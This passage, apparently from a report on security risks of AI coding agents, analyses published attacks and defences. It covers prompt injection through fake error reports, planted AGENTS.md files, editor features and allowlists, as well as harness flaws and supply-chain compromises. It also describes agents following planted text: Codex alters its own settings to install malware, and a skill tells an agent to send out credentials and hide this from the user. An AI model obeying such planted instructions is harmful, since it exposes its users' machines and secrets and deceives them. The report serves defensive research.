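The nearest figure comes from *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which measured how often models include malicious web addresses in code without being asked to. It tested what models write when first asked, not what an agent does after a download fails. Of the programs generated by models released in 2024, 4.24% contained a malicious address. Seven models from 2025 produced malicious code for between 12.9% and 47.3% of a further set of prompts. These higher rates do not describe ordinary requests, because the set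 was limited to prompts that had led all four earlier models to produce malicious code.

An agent that recalls an address from memory when a download fails could likewise produce a malicious one. But an agent can look up an address before using it, and many failed downloads have a well-known replacement, so the true rate of malicious addresses could be much lower than 4.24% per attempt.

Researchers could get a first estimate by checking the requests that Boundary-Bench's network filter blocked and logged against databases of known malicious sites, as Unit 42 did with the addresses that its models invented. The databases would miss brand-new malicious sites, and Boundary-Bench's 89 tasks may not resemble ordinary work. A better study would give agents everyday tasks, make some downloads fail, and compare the new sources the agents try with those they try in matching runs where every download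 works. This would separate the risk of persisting after a failure from the risk of going online at all.

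## Demonstrated flaws in released coding agents

The 0DIN demonstration worked on a product that anyone could install. Security researchers have published many similar demonstrations, usually after reporting the flaw to the vendor and giving it time to respond.

A successful demonstration proves that the attack was possible in the version tested. It doesn't show that a criminal has ever used the attack. It also doesn't show how often the attack works, because researchers publish the attempts that succeed and seldom say how many failed.

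Some of these flaws are ordinary software bugs that a patch can fix. Others exist because the model acts on what it reads, and installing the latest version may not fully fix those.

### An API key sent before the user had agreed

Claude Code can load settings from a project's own files, so that a team can share one configuration. One setting controls where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that a stranger's project could change this address to an attacker's server. Each request carried the user's API key, which lets a program use Anthropic's models at the account owner's expense.

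The user only had to clone the project and start Claude Code in it. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a new project, but it sent several requests before the user could answer. The model did not cause this, because the harness selected the wrong server before the model received anything.

Besides running up a bill, a thief could use the key to access files that the victim's colleagues had uploaded, because several keys can share a storage area called a workspace. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, showed that one stolen key was enough to get this access.

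Check Point reported the flaw on October 28, 2025, and dates Anthropic's fix to December 28, while The Hacker News (2026) dates the fix, version 2.0.65, to January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it makes any network request. Anthropic published the flaw in January 2026 as CVE-2026-21852, its number in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. Its severity score is 5.3 out of 10. Watchstack's *API Key Exfiltration in Claude Code* (2026) lists no public attack code for the flaw but includes an automated forecast that puts the chance of exploitation at about 23%. Neither figure shows whether anyone has exploited it.

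The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let a project's settings for Git, the program that tracks its versions, make seven coding agents run an attacker's commands. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September. An ordinary clone does not copy these settings, so the victim would normally have to receive the project another way, such as in an archive file.

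### Plugins that did not match the reviewed code

A plugin adds tools or instructions to an agent, and a plugin marketplace is a catalog that lists where to download each one. Pinning is meant to protect against changes made after review, like the one to the skill in AIR's experiment. The marketplace records the fingerprint of one commit, a saved snapshot of the plugin's code, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

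In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman found that whoever controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up names. The agent would contact the expected repository, install different code and still report the pinned version. That code then had the same access to the machine as the user running the agent.

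The attack works only if the victim has already installed the plugin, though AIR calls it "zero-click". Sakis (2026) adds in *Plugin4Shell* that it needs no click only when automatic updates are on. The attacker must also control the repository, by being the plugin's author, stealing a maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. Such control is plausible, since AIR's earlier work on repository takeovers concerned 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents.

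The claim that the flaw affected "millions of agents" is harder to accept. AIR itself says that GitHub rejects the misleading names that the attack needs on three of the four agents. A plugin hosted on GitHub would therefore have been exposed only in Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different version of the flaw. The number of people at risk depends on how many used plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, which gives it a reason to emphasize the danger.

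The vendors responded very differently:

| Agent | Status by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released June 16 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

According to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the repair takes one line of code that compares what arrived with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic made the repair, but Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of it in the nine release notes for version 2.1.179, so a developer who relied on those notes could not know that the update was urgent. OpenAI did list the new check in its changelog. None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by September 18, and the flaw had no CVE number.

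Claude Code's users had about three months to update before the details became public. Copilot's users had no fix to install when they learned of the flaw, and GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as immune to this kind of change.

### Fake error reports

Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from their software. A company's website contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send a report when something breaks. Sentry considers the key safe to publish because it only allows people to submit reports, not read them. But anyone can copy the key and submit a fake report.

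Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) demonstrated that a fake bug report, which is mostly a nuisance to a human reader, can be much more harmful when a coding agent reads it. The attack, which Tenet calls agentjacking, only works if the developer has connected the agent to Sentry, an error-tracking service, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and asks it to fix the latest errors. The fake report contains what looks like Sentry's own advice. The agent follows this advice and downloads and runs a package chosen by the attacker.

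Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the package in the demonstration was Tenet's own, published on the public npm registry. A malicious one could have stolen the developer's cloud keys and GitHub credentials. npm 12's restriction on install scripts, introduced the following month, would probably not have stopped it, because the agent ran the package directly. A domain filter might not have either, because the agent contacted only Sentry and npm before the package ran, and a company that uses both will normally have approved them.

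*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attacks had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also reports that agents ran the attacker's code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. The 85% is far above the 11% to 30% that Zhao and colleagues measured in *LivePI*. One possible reason is that the planted text answers the developer's request. An agent asked to fix an error is looking for advice on fixing it, so that advice may seem less suspicious than an instruction on a web page to install something.

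The 85% figure needs some caution because it is unclear what Tenet counted. Muncaster describes a test on more than 100 "real-world targets". Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on fake errors "in controlled testing", but also that it confirmed execution at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The figure could mean 85 successes against 100 targets, or 100 successes in about 118 attempts.

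Tenet also found 2,388 organizations whose public keys would accept a fake report. The 85% should not be applied to that number, because a company can use Sentry without connecting it to any coding agent. Tenet's August follow-up, "Ghostjacking", also relies on fake reports. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall*, reports Tenet's finding that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but the same doubt applies to that figure.

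Tenet argues that the flaw is "a limitation of the models themselves" and that no patch can remove it. It is probably right about the cause, and David C's explanation of prompt injection agrees. But protections outside the model are still possible. A harness could ask before running a package that the project has never used, or keep the developer's credentials out of reach while the agent investigates errors. Tenet specializes in securing AI agents, so its conclusion that only monitoring the agent as it runs can catch the attack favors its own business.

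### When the editor makes the request

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed a collection of flaws in AI-powered code editors under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a full-featured code editor.) OffSeq's *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* explains that the flaws all involve planted instructions combined with legitimate editor features. Many of those features are older than coding agents and were reasonably safe when only a person could trigger them.

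In one of Marzouk's examples, planted text gets the agent to put private data into a web address on the attacker's server and save that address in a project file. The editor then automatically opens the address to look for a description of the file's format, and so sends the data to the attacker. The agent only edits a file, which many editors allow without asking the user, so restricting the agent's own web tool would not prevent this leak.

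The user had to open the editor and give the agent a task that brought the planted text into its context. Other flaws in the collection let an attacker run code by having the agent change the editor's settings.

The flaws were spread over many products, so no single patch could fix them all. Marzouk reported more than 30, of which 24 had CVE numbers when he published. Cursor and other products fixed the automatic request, while Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code by adding a security warning. An editor's safety depends on its version and on which of its features an agent can still trigger.

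### Rehberger's Codex demonstration, a year later

Johann Rehberger's August 2025 attack on the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex shows how an allowlist can fail. The user had to turn on internet access, choose OpenAI's preset list of approved domains, and give Codex a task that led it to text he had planted. Codex then downloaded and ran a program that put its container under his remote control.

The program came from a server that Rehberger had rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The preset allowlist worked as designed, but it approved an Azure domain under which any customer could run a server.

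OpenAI could close that route by removing one entry. The broader weakness is harder to fix, because developers need sites such as GitHub, where strangers can also publish. As of May 2026, internet access was still off by default while the agent worked, which is the strongest protection against this attack.

The models have changed more. Since Rehberger's test, OpenAI has replaced the model several times, and GPT-5.3-Codex resisted every planted web page in *LivePI*, so his original text could well fail today. But the same model failed against every group-chat attack in *LivePI*. Rehberger's 2025 demonstration is therefore out of date as a measure of Codex but still useful as a warning about allowlists.

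### What a patch can close

One way to classify a flaw is by whether the attack would still work if the model ignored every instruction planted in what it reads. Attacks using CVE-2026-21852 and Plugin4Shell would still work because those flaws are in the harness, while Agentjacking would fail. The IDEsaster flaws need both a model that follows planted text and an editor feature that makes its actions harmful, so a vendor can stop the attack by fixing the editor feature without improving the model.

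| Flaw | What a software fix can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21852 | Hold back requests until the user trusts the project | The user may trust a malicious project |
| Plugin4Shell | Reject code that does not match the pin | Reviewers may have approved harmful code |
| IDEsaster | Stop the editor feature, or ask first | The model may still follow planted text |
| Agentjacking | Filter known wording, or ask before running new packages | Attackers can reword the report, and users may approve |
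| Rehberger's attack | Remove a domain from the allowlist | Strangers can publish on other approved domains |

Some of these fixes are also easier to verify than others. AIR could test Codex 0.146.0 and confirm that it rejected mismatched code. Researchers can't confirm in the same way that a model will never follow a fake error report. They can only try many reports and count the failures, and a model that resisted 50 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 6%.

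A better model may still reduce the danger a great deal. An unpatched bug may matter more in practice than a rare lapse by the model; Plugin4Shell, for example, worked however careful the model was. Updating Claude Code past version 2.1.179 fixes that flaw, but anyone who connects an agent to Sentry needs to consider what the agent could reach if it were fooled.

### Has the user accepted the risk?

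Vendors sometimes agree that an attack works but decline to treat it as a vulnerability. PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated such an attack on GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot. A user cloned an unfamiliar project and asked for help understanding it. The README contained planted text, and Copilot downloaded and ran malware without asking for approval. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", in a reply quoted in sarelta's *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*. GitHub added that it might make the feature stricter.

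There is a reasonable case for this position. Developers install coding agents to run code, including other people's. Someone who clones a malicious project and runs its tests can lose their credentials without using an agent, and nobody would call that a flaw in the command shell. If a vendor asks whether the user trusts a project and the user says yes, the project's code runs because the user wanted it to. Sentry takes a related position. According to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*, it describes its MCP service as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop, who would presumably notice a strange command.

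The argument depends on what the user was told, as an earlier flaw that Donenfeld and Vanunu found in Claude Code shows. A project could include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. According to the trust dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt before anything ran. Instead, the project's command ran as soon as they accepted. In August 2025, Anthropic addressed this with a clearer warning, so users still accept the risk but have a better idea of what it is.

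A clearer warning helps only users who read it, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. So asking for the user's approval is more useful for establishing who is responsible than for preventing harm.

The argument that users accepted the risk is much weaker when a product promises a safeguard that then fails. The Copilot CLI user had agreed to let an agent read a project, but had reason to expect it to ask before downloading and running a program. The potential victims of Plugin4Shell had chosen plugins that someone had reviewed and pinned. With CVE-2026-21852, the key left the machine while the trust prompt was still on the screen, before the user had accepted anything.

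## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Attackers have reached real developers through coding agents and the products built around them. In the known cases that reached the most people, the attacker stole a credential or altered software that developers already used. Unlike in most of the demonstrations, no agent had to open a hostile web page.

### How common planted text is

An agent can act on planted instructions only if it encounters them. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) counts them in one kind of file, the guides that websites publish for language models.

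In July 2026 Common Crawl's crawler requested these files from a large random sample of sites it could reach, plus some already known to publish them. It received 584,107 files containing text. The researchers searched these for telltale phrases and graded the matches. They found mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, in 3,793 files, and pushy promotion, such as a request not to mention competitors, in 102. Only 10 files matched the highest grade, classic prompt injections.

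The researchers read all ten. Six were false alarms, including two from an engineer's blog about how language models work. Of the four real ones, one was a security researcher's clearly labelled test, one asked the reader to become a catgirl, one was a joke about poisoning crawlers' logs, and the last asked the model to behave like a dog and fetch another file from the same site. Common Crawl concludes that technically minded people planted all four to make a point. Still, an agent that obeyed the last one would have made a request chosen by a stranger.

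Four in 584,107 is about one file in 146,000. The true number could be much higher, because the search matches only certain phrases and nobody knows what share of planted instructions it misses. But planted instructions would be common in these files only if the search missed nearly all of them. Even if it found only one in a hundred planted instructions, the collection would contain about 400, or one file in 1,500.

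But the ones it misses could easily be the most dangerous. An attacker has good reason to avoid stock phrases and write something that looks like ordinary documentation. A site can also show planted text only to agents, as Paul's did, and give Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page.

Hertz and colleagues found unclaimed names in llms.txt files, which suggests that mistakes may be a bigger danger there than planted text. Attackers who target coding agents may also prefer places where those agents work, such as GitHub, where *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found real attacks.

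### A planted file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes a coding agent that tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious, on a company's computer. The agent was working in the user's Downloads folder, where a planted AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to install the package. Nobody could say how the file had got there. Forever Security's software blocked the installation, and none of the package's code ran.

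Forever's theory is that a website put the file there. A web page can save a file named AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder, and an agent that starts in that folder reads it. Forever built a page that did this. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the news site BleepingComputer found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking, though they show a notification, while Brave asks first. The method therefore works, but this attacker may have used another one. For example, the user could have unpacked the file from an archive, or another program could have written it.

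It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done. David notes that function-color belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file started the installation through a program found on macOS. If the customer's computer was a Mac, the package might have installed without working as its author intended.

Forever then tested the attacker's file on Codex. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex "ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts". Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opens a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. Codex changed its own settings, then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's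 command.

The file's length and dullness helped the attack. It contained about 13 kilobytes of what looked like engineering guidelines, whereas Codex refused a short request to install the package. In the study of altered rule files, however, planted text seemed to work less well when it was a small part of what the model read. The results may differ because in Forever's case the attacker also wrote the surrounding text and could use it to make the instruction look routine.

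The researchers had to write their own file to attack Claude Code. It presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to a server that an attacker would control. The attack worked about half the time. Its effect was similar to that of CVE-2026-21852, the flaw that leaked API keys before the user had agreed to anything, but here the model made the change itself. Forever found Claude much harder to fool than Codex, but the two rates are not a fair comparison of the products because the files and their aims differed.

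Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its numbers. He also notes that since September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders that lack Claude Code's own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, so an attacker can now target both products with the same file.

Forever's account doesn't make clear how many people are exposed. In its executive summary, Forever states that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In its note for managers, it makes the much weaker claim that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents. In both cases, a single employee could presumably be enough for a company to count, so the share of developers at risk may be far lower.

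### When an agent or its harness helps the attacker

In the Downloads case, the agent was about to harm its own user. A compromise at Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, shows how attackers can use one agent against thousands of other people.

In December 2025 Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude read each new issue, or bug report, on their GitHub project. Claude could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains the weakness step by step:

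1. An attacker could write an issue title that got Claude to run the attacker's code.
2. The job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly release.
3. The attacker could replace files in that storage, and the release job would then run them.
4. The release job had access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until he made the report public 39 days later, and then removed the job within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On February 17 someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline, which stayed up for about eight hours.

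The new version was the same as the real one except for an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Cline reports no stolen data and no malicious code, but the attacker could have installed almost anything.

Reports usually put the number affected at about 4,000. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* attributes this figure to the security company StepSecurity, which counted downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a grith.ai blog headline that counts those downloads as machines, but one machine can download a package several times, and scanners download packages too. Some installations were certainly real, because Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

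Grith.ai also states as fact that the attacker got the token through an issue title, while Cline says only that an attacker could have. The explanation is still likely, since Cline credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly release jobs, which had access to the publishing credentials.

The Miasma worm of mid-2026, malware that spread by copying itself, worked without any help from a model. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* counts 121 affected repositories. In one of them, the attacker added six files in a single change that looked like a routine update. One file contained the malware, and the other five were settings files that started it.

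Across the campaign, SafeDep found seven kinds of settings file, for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, the code editor VS Code and three package managers. Some start the malware when a developer opens the folder or begins an agent session, and others when the developer installs dependencies or runs tests. The malware looks for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and sends them to public GitHub repositories that the attacker created, so a domain filter that allows GitHub would not block the transfer.

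The agent's role in Miasma depends on the product. Vaughan (2026), writing about Codex, notes that Claude Code's start-up hooks can run a command directly, whereas an AGENTS.md file only adds text to the context. The model would then have to decide to run the command, and Codex's approval rules could still block it. Most of the products first ask the user to trust a new project, but SafeDep observes that developers often accept the prompt without reading it.

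Only three of the seven settings files belong to AI coding products, so the worm would have threatened even developers who never used an agent. SafeDep, which sells protection against such attacks, counted repositories, so its figure does not show how many developers opened one or lost a credential.

Google has found similar files through VirusTotal, its service for checking suspicious uploads. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe a supposed coding challenge whose settings file downloaded and ran code when someone opened the project. They link it to campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that lure IT professionals with technical tests.

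Attackers also publish skills that are malicious from the start, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that the number of uploaded skill files with risky or malicious instructions has risen steadily since the beginning of 2026. One file directed the agent to send credentials to an outside server as "maintenance" and not to mention it to the user. It had been active for nearly two months without any scanner flagging it.

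The uploads show that people are writing such skills, but not that agents are loading them. An increase could partly reflect growth in the number of skills of every kind, or more people checking skills because they are worried. Google, which sells the detection system that flagged these files, does not report a number of victims.

Attackers may target agents' settings more often as package registries improve their defences. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) summarizes the security company Intel 471's review of ten months of attacks up to June 2026. Intel 471 expects new registry controls to make established methods less reliable, and found attackers already probing the settings files of products such as Cursor and Claude Desktop.

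### When attackers target the product itself

On October 29, 2026, an attacker put an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace for editor add-ons. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It was designed to give the attacker remote access to each machine, but errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights would normally have prevented this. It did send the attacker details such as the user's name, the machine's address and the names of its environment variables, which often hold credentials. Cursor later got the hosting provider to take the attacker's server offline.

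The attack did not require any action by an agent, but records of old agent sessions helped the attacker get in. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the breach to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company it used for training and running models. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key opened a store of traces, which are records of what coding agents had read and done, mostly from 2025. Some traces still contained API credentials, which the attackers used to enter other Cursor systems and steal more data. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor's explanation that a credential from the stolen data then let the attacker place the altered extension in the marketplace.

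Cursor says that under 0.05% of users had traces exposed and under 0.01% of customers had API credentials compromised. But the breach shows that a secret can leak even if the agent never contacts a malicious domain, a risk that the formula for theft leaves out. The agent may read the secret during its work, and the record of that session can leak a year later.

Another attacker targeted developers' Codex login credentials. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported on codexui-android, an npm package with about 29,000 weekly downloads that lets people control Codex remotely through a web page. Aikido Security, whose researcher Charlie Eriksen found the theft, said that for about a month the package had sent the user's Codex login tokens to an attacker's server every time it was used. The package worked as advertised, and its public source code on GitHub was clean, so a careful developer or agent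 could have read that code without finding anything wrong.

The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* adds that two Android apps with more than 60,000 combined downloads stole tokens in the same way. One of the stolen tokens does not expire, and Eriksen warns that a thief could use it to impersonate the developer indefinitely. The number of people who lost tokens is unknown. Aikido also sells protection.

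Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files that sent Claude Code's requests through unrelated third-party servers. They treat these files as a way to hijack the agent, and whoever runs such a server can read the user's prompts and code. But the files may not always have been attacks on the people using them, because both included an API key and some users may have installed them on purpose to get cheaper access.

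### Who made the request?

Agents played very different parts in these incidents, and the evidence for each comes from someone with an interest in the result.

| Incident | Agent's part | Reach | Confirmed harm | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in Downloads folder | Tried to install the malicious package | One computer | None | Forever Security, which sells monitoring |
| Cline | Probably ran the attacker's code | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted installation of a legitimate program | Cline |
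| Miasma | Its harness could start the malware | 121 repositories | Victims not counted | SafeDep, which sells protection |
| codexui-android | Its login tokens were the target | About 29,000 downloads a week | Stolen tokens, number unknown | Aikido, which sells protection |
| Cursor's marketplace | Attackers imitated it and searched its records | At most 5,000 users | Stolen data, including credentials | Cursor |

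Security companies have a reason to emphasize the danger. Cline and Cursor could examine their own systems, so their timelines are probably reliable, but they had customers to reassure and chose what to publish.

An agent is known to have tried to fetch the harmful item itself in only one of the five incidents, and Forever's software stopped it. None of the five is a confirmed case of an agent harming its user by downloading something malicious during ordinary work.

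This could mean that such cases are rare or that nobody is recording them. Incident reports usually explain how a malicious package got onto a registry, not who or what installed it. If agents had made, say, 400 of the 4,000 downloads of the altered Cline, the published accounts would look the same.

Ordinary logs often can't show whether an agent or a person made a request. When an agent installs a package through a shell, the registry receives a request from npm, just as it would if the developer had typed the command. Both requests also reach a company's network filter from the same computer. Some agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, but Forever Security found that roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser, and such a visit can look like the user's own.

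Records on the machine, like those that Hertz's test packages collected, are more useful. A harness can also keep a transcript of every command the model requested, but as Cursor's breach shows, a company that stores transcripts may also be storing its users' credentials. Attribution is easier in a cloud container that only the agent uses, because the developer isn't browsing there.

Agents probably don't download malware on their own very often. Very little planted text has been found in Common Crawl, and an attacker with a stolen publishing token doesn't need to wait for an agent to find the right page. The attacker who used one against Cline got thousands of downloads in eight hours.

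But some cases have surely gone unnoticed. Forever investigated the file in the Downloads folder because its software had blocked a package already known to be malicious. The campaign behind that package had gone unnoticed for about two years, and a file that named a new package might have been missed too. A developer whose key is stolen may never find out which request exposed it. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has yet robbed thousands of developers through planted web pages, since so many victims would have been hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence against occasional thefts.

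## How well the defences work

Each defence lowers at least one of the four factors in the formula for theft. Training makes a model less likely to act on planted text, while network limits make hostile content harder to reach and stolen data harder to send. Keeping credentials away from the agent leaves less to steal. Most of these measures also reduce how much work agents finish, because coding agents need other people's text and code.

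### Models trained to resist planted text

Developers train models to respect the labels that rank text by its source, an approach that Maloyan and Namiot call an instruction hierarchy. Some vendors now publish tests of this training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives detailed figures for coding. In one test, the security company Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public contests that had each worked on several models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the coding scenarios alone, the rate for 15 tries was 0.3%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2% for 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

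These attacks are fixed, but a real attacker can change the text when an attack fails. Gray Swan therefore also built Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its attempts. The company trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks.

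The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. The "probes" are extra software that inspects each tool result and flags text that looks like a planted instruction.

| Model | First attacker | First attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
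| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% on the same scenarios when only the attacker had improved. A very low rate can therefore mean that the model is strong or that the test is weak. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. In *LivePI*, two of the four attacks that used links to a repository or package succeeded against the same model.

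Anthropic considers the stronger test "highly permissive", because Shade practiced on the same scenarios used in the test and real attackers seldom get 200 tries. This objection is fair, but it applies less to coding than to email. An attacker who publishes a software project can guess that the victim will ask an agent to install it or run its tests, and can test the attack on the same product the victim uses, whereas someone who plants text in an email has little idea what the recipient will ask an agent to do with it.

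Repeated attempts helped Shade less than its average success rate would suggest. With probes on, 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, 200 attempts at each would break into about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke into only 18. Some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk of any one task. The stronger attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with probes on.

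### When one safeguard weakens another

Most of Fable 5.1's results in that table come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Opus 4.8 answers the ones it flags. Planted instructions often look like such requests. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.8% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64%, and every successful attack was again on Opus 4.8.

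Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 of the attacks it faced directly in the stronger test. That result may overstate its resistance, because the classifier chose which attacks reached it and may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against earlier models. The combined rate is more useful to developers, because they get the older model whenever the classifier triggers. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

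The probes also helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate by 80% for Opus 5 and 77% for Fable 5.1, but by only 19% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's statement that the probes reduce attacks "substantially across models" is therefore too generous. An attack subtle enough to fool the most resistant model may also get past a probe. If so, we can't estimate how often attacks get past both by multiplying the two separate failure rates.

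Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. It also says that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### One model, five success rates

Opus 4.8 produced much of the output in Anthropic's tests, so these tests can be compared with those of Yang and colleagues, who attacked the same model with disguised code.

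| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | How the attacker prepared | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's contest attacks | Reused old attacks | 0.06% of runs |
| Shade, first version | Trained on the test scenarios | 9.8% of attempts |
| Yang and colleagues, replayed projects | Reused projects that had worked elsewhere | 28% to 29% of replays |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | Up to 12 versions for each project | 41% of projects |
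| Shade, stronger version | Trained longer on the same scenarios | About 89% of attempts |

(The last figure follows from the 56.9% overall rate and the 64% of requests that Opus 4.8 answered. A few of the runs in the first row may have used a different fallback model.)

These tests differ in more than the attacker's effort. In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 4.8 received only what the classifier had diverted to it, and Yang and colleagues counted projects in one case and replays in the other. It would be a mistake to choose a coding agent based on any one of these numbers.

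Separate detection programs have the same weakness. Maloyan and Namiot summarize tests by Nasr and colleagues of six programs that look for planted instructions. In the developers' own evaluations, at most 12% of attacks got past any of the programs. When attackers could adapt to the program, between 78% and 93% did. Maloyan and Namiot ran no tests themselves, and their review covers research only up to December 2025. Its counts are also inconsistent, with 18 defences in the abstract and 12 in the introduction. But Shade's results since then fit the same pattern.

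### Security rules in the prompt

A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can write the system prompt. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether security rules in the system prompt make coding agents safer. The system writes these rules automatically from known attacks or from records of an agent's past failures. A hostile request could persuade the model not to load an ordinary skill, so SkillShield puts the full set of rules in the system prompt before the session begins.

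The researchers tested the defence with six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful programming requests. One set of rules covering every type of threat reduced the share of harmful commands that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and requires its own computing power, performed about as well. The severity of the malware that agents wrote when asked fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

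Rules for a single type of threat worked much better, with a rate of 14.5%, but an operator has to know in advance which threat to expect. General rules do worse partly because the system prompt has limited space, so covering 27 types of threat means leaving out details. Combining pieces of the specific rules in the same space recovered 59% of the difference, which would put the rate near 26%.

The rules seem to interfere little with normal work. Agents refused only 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds, although Wu and colleagues did not check whether the agents could still finish the tasks.

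The larger problem is that the harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' tests came from the user. They make no separate claim about instructions planted in a project, and they did not test an attacker who adapts to the rules. A model that refuses to steal credentials for its user may still run a setup script that steals them. When Zhu and colleagues added similar rules to a set of skills, the rules barely reduced leaks from planted code.

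### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

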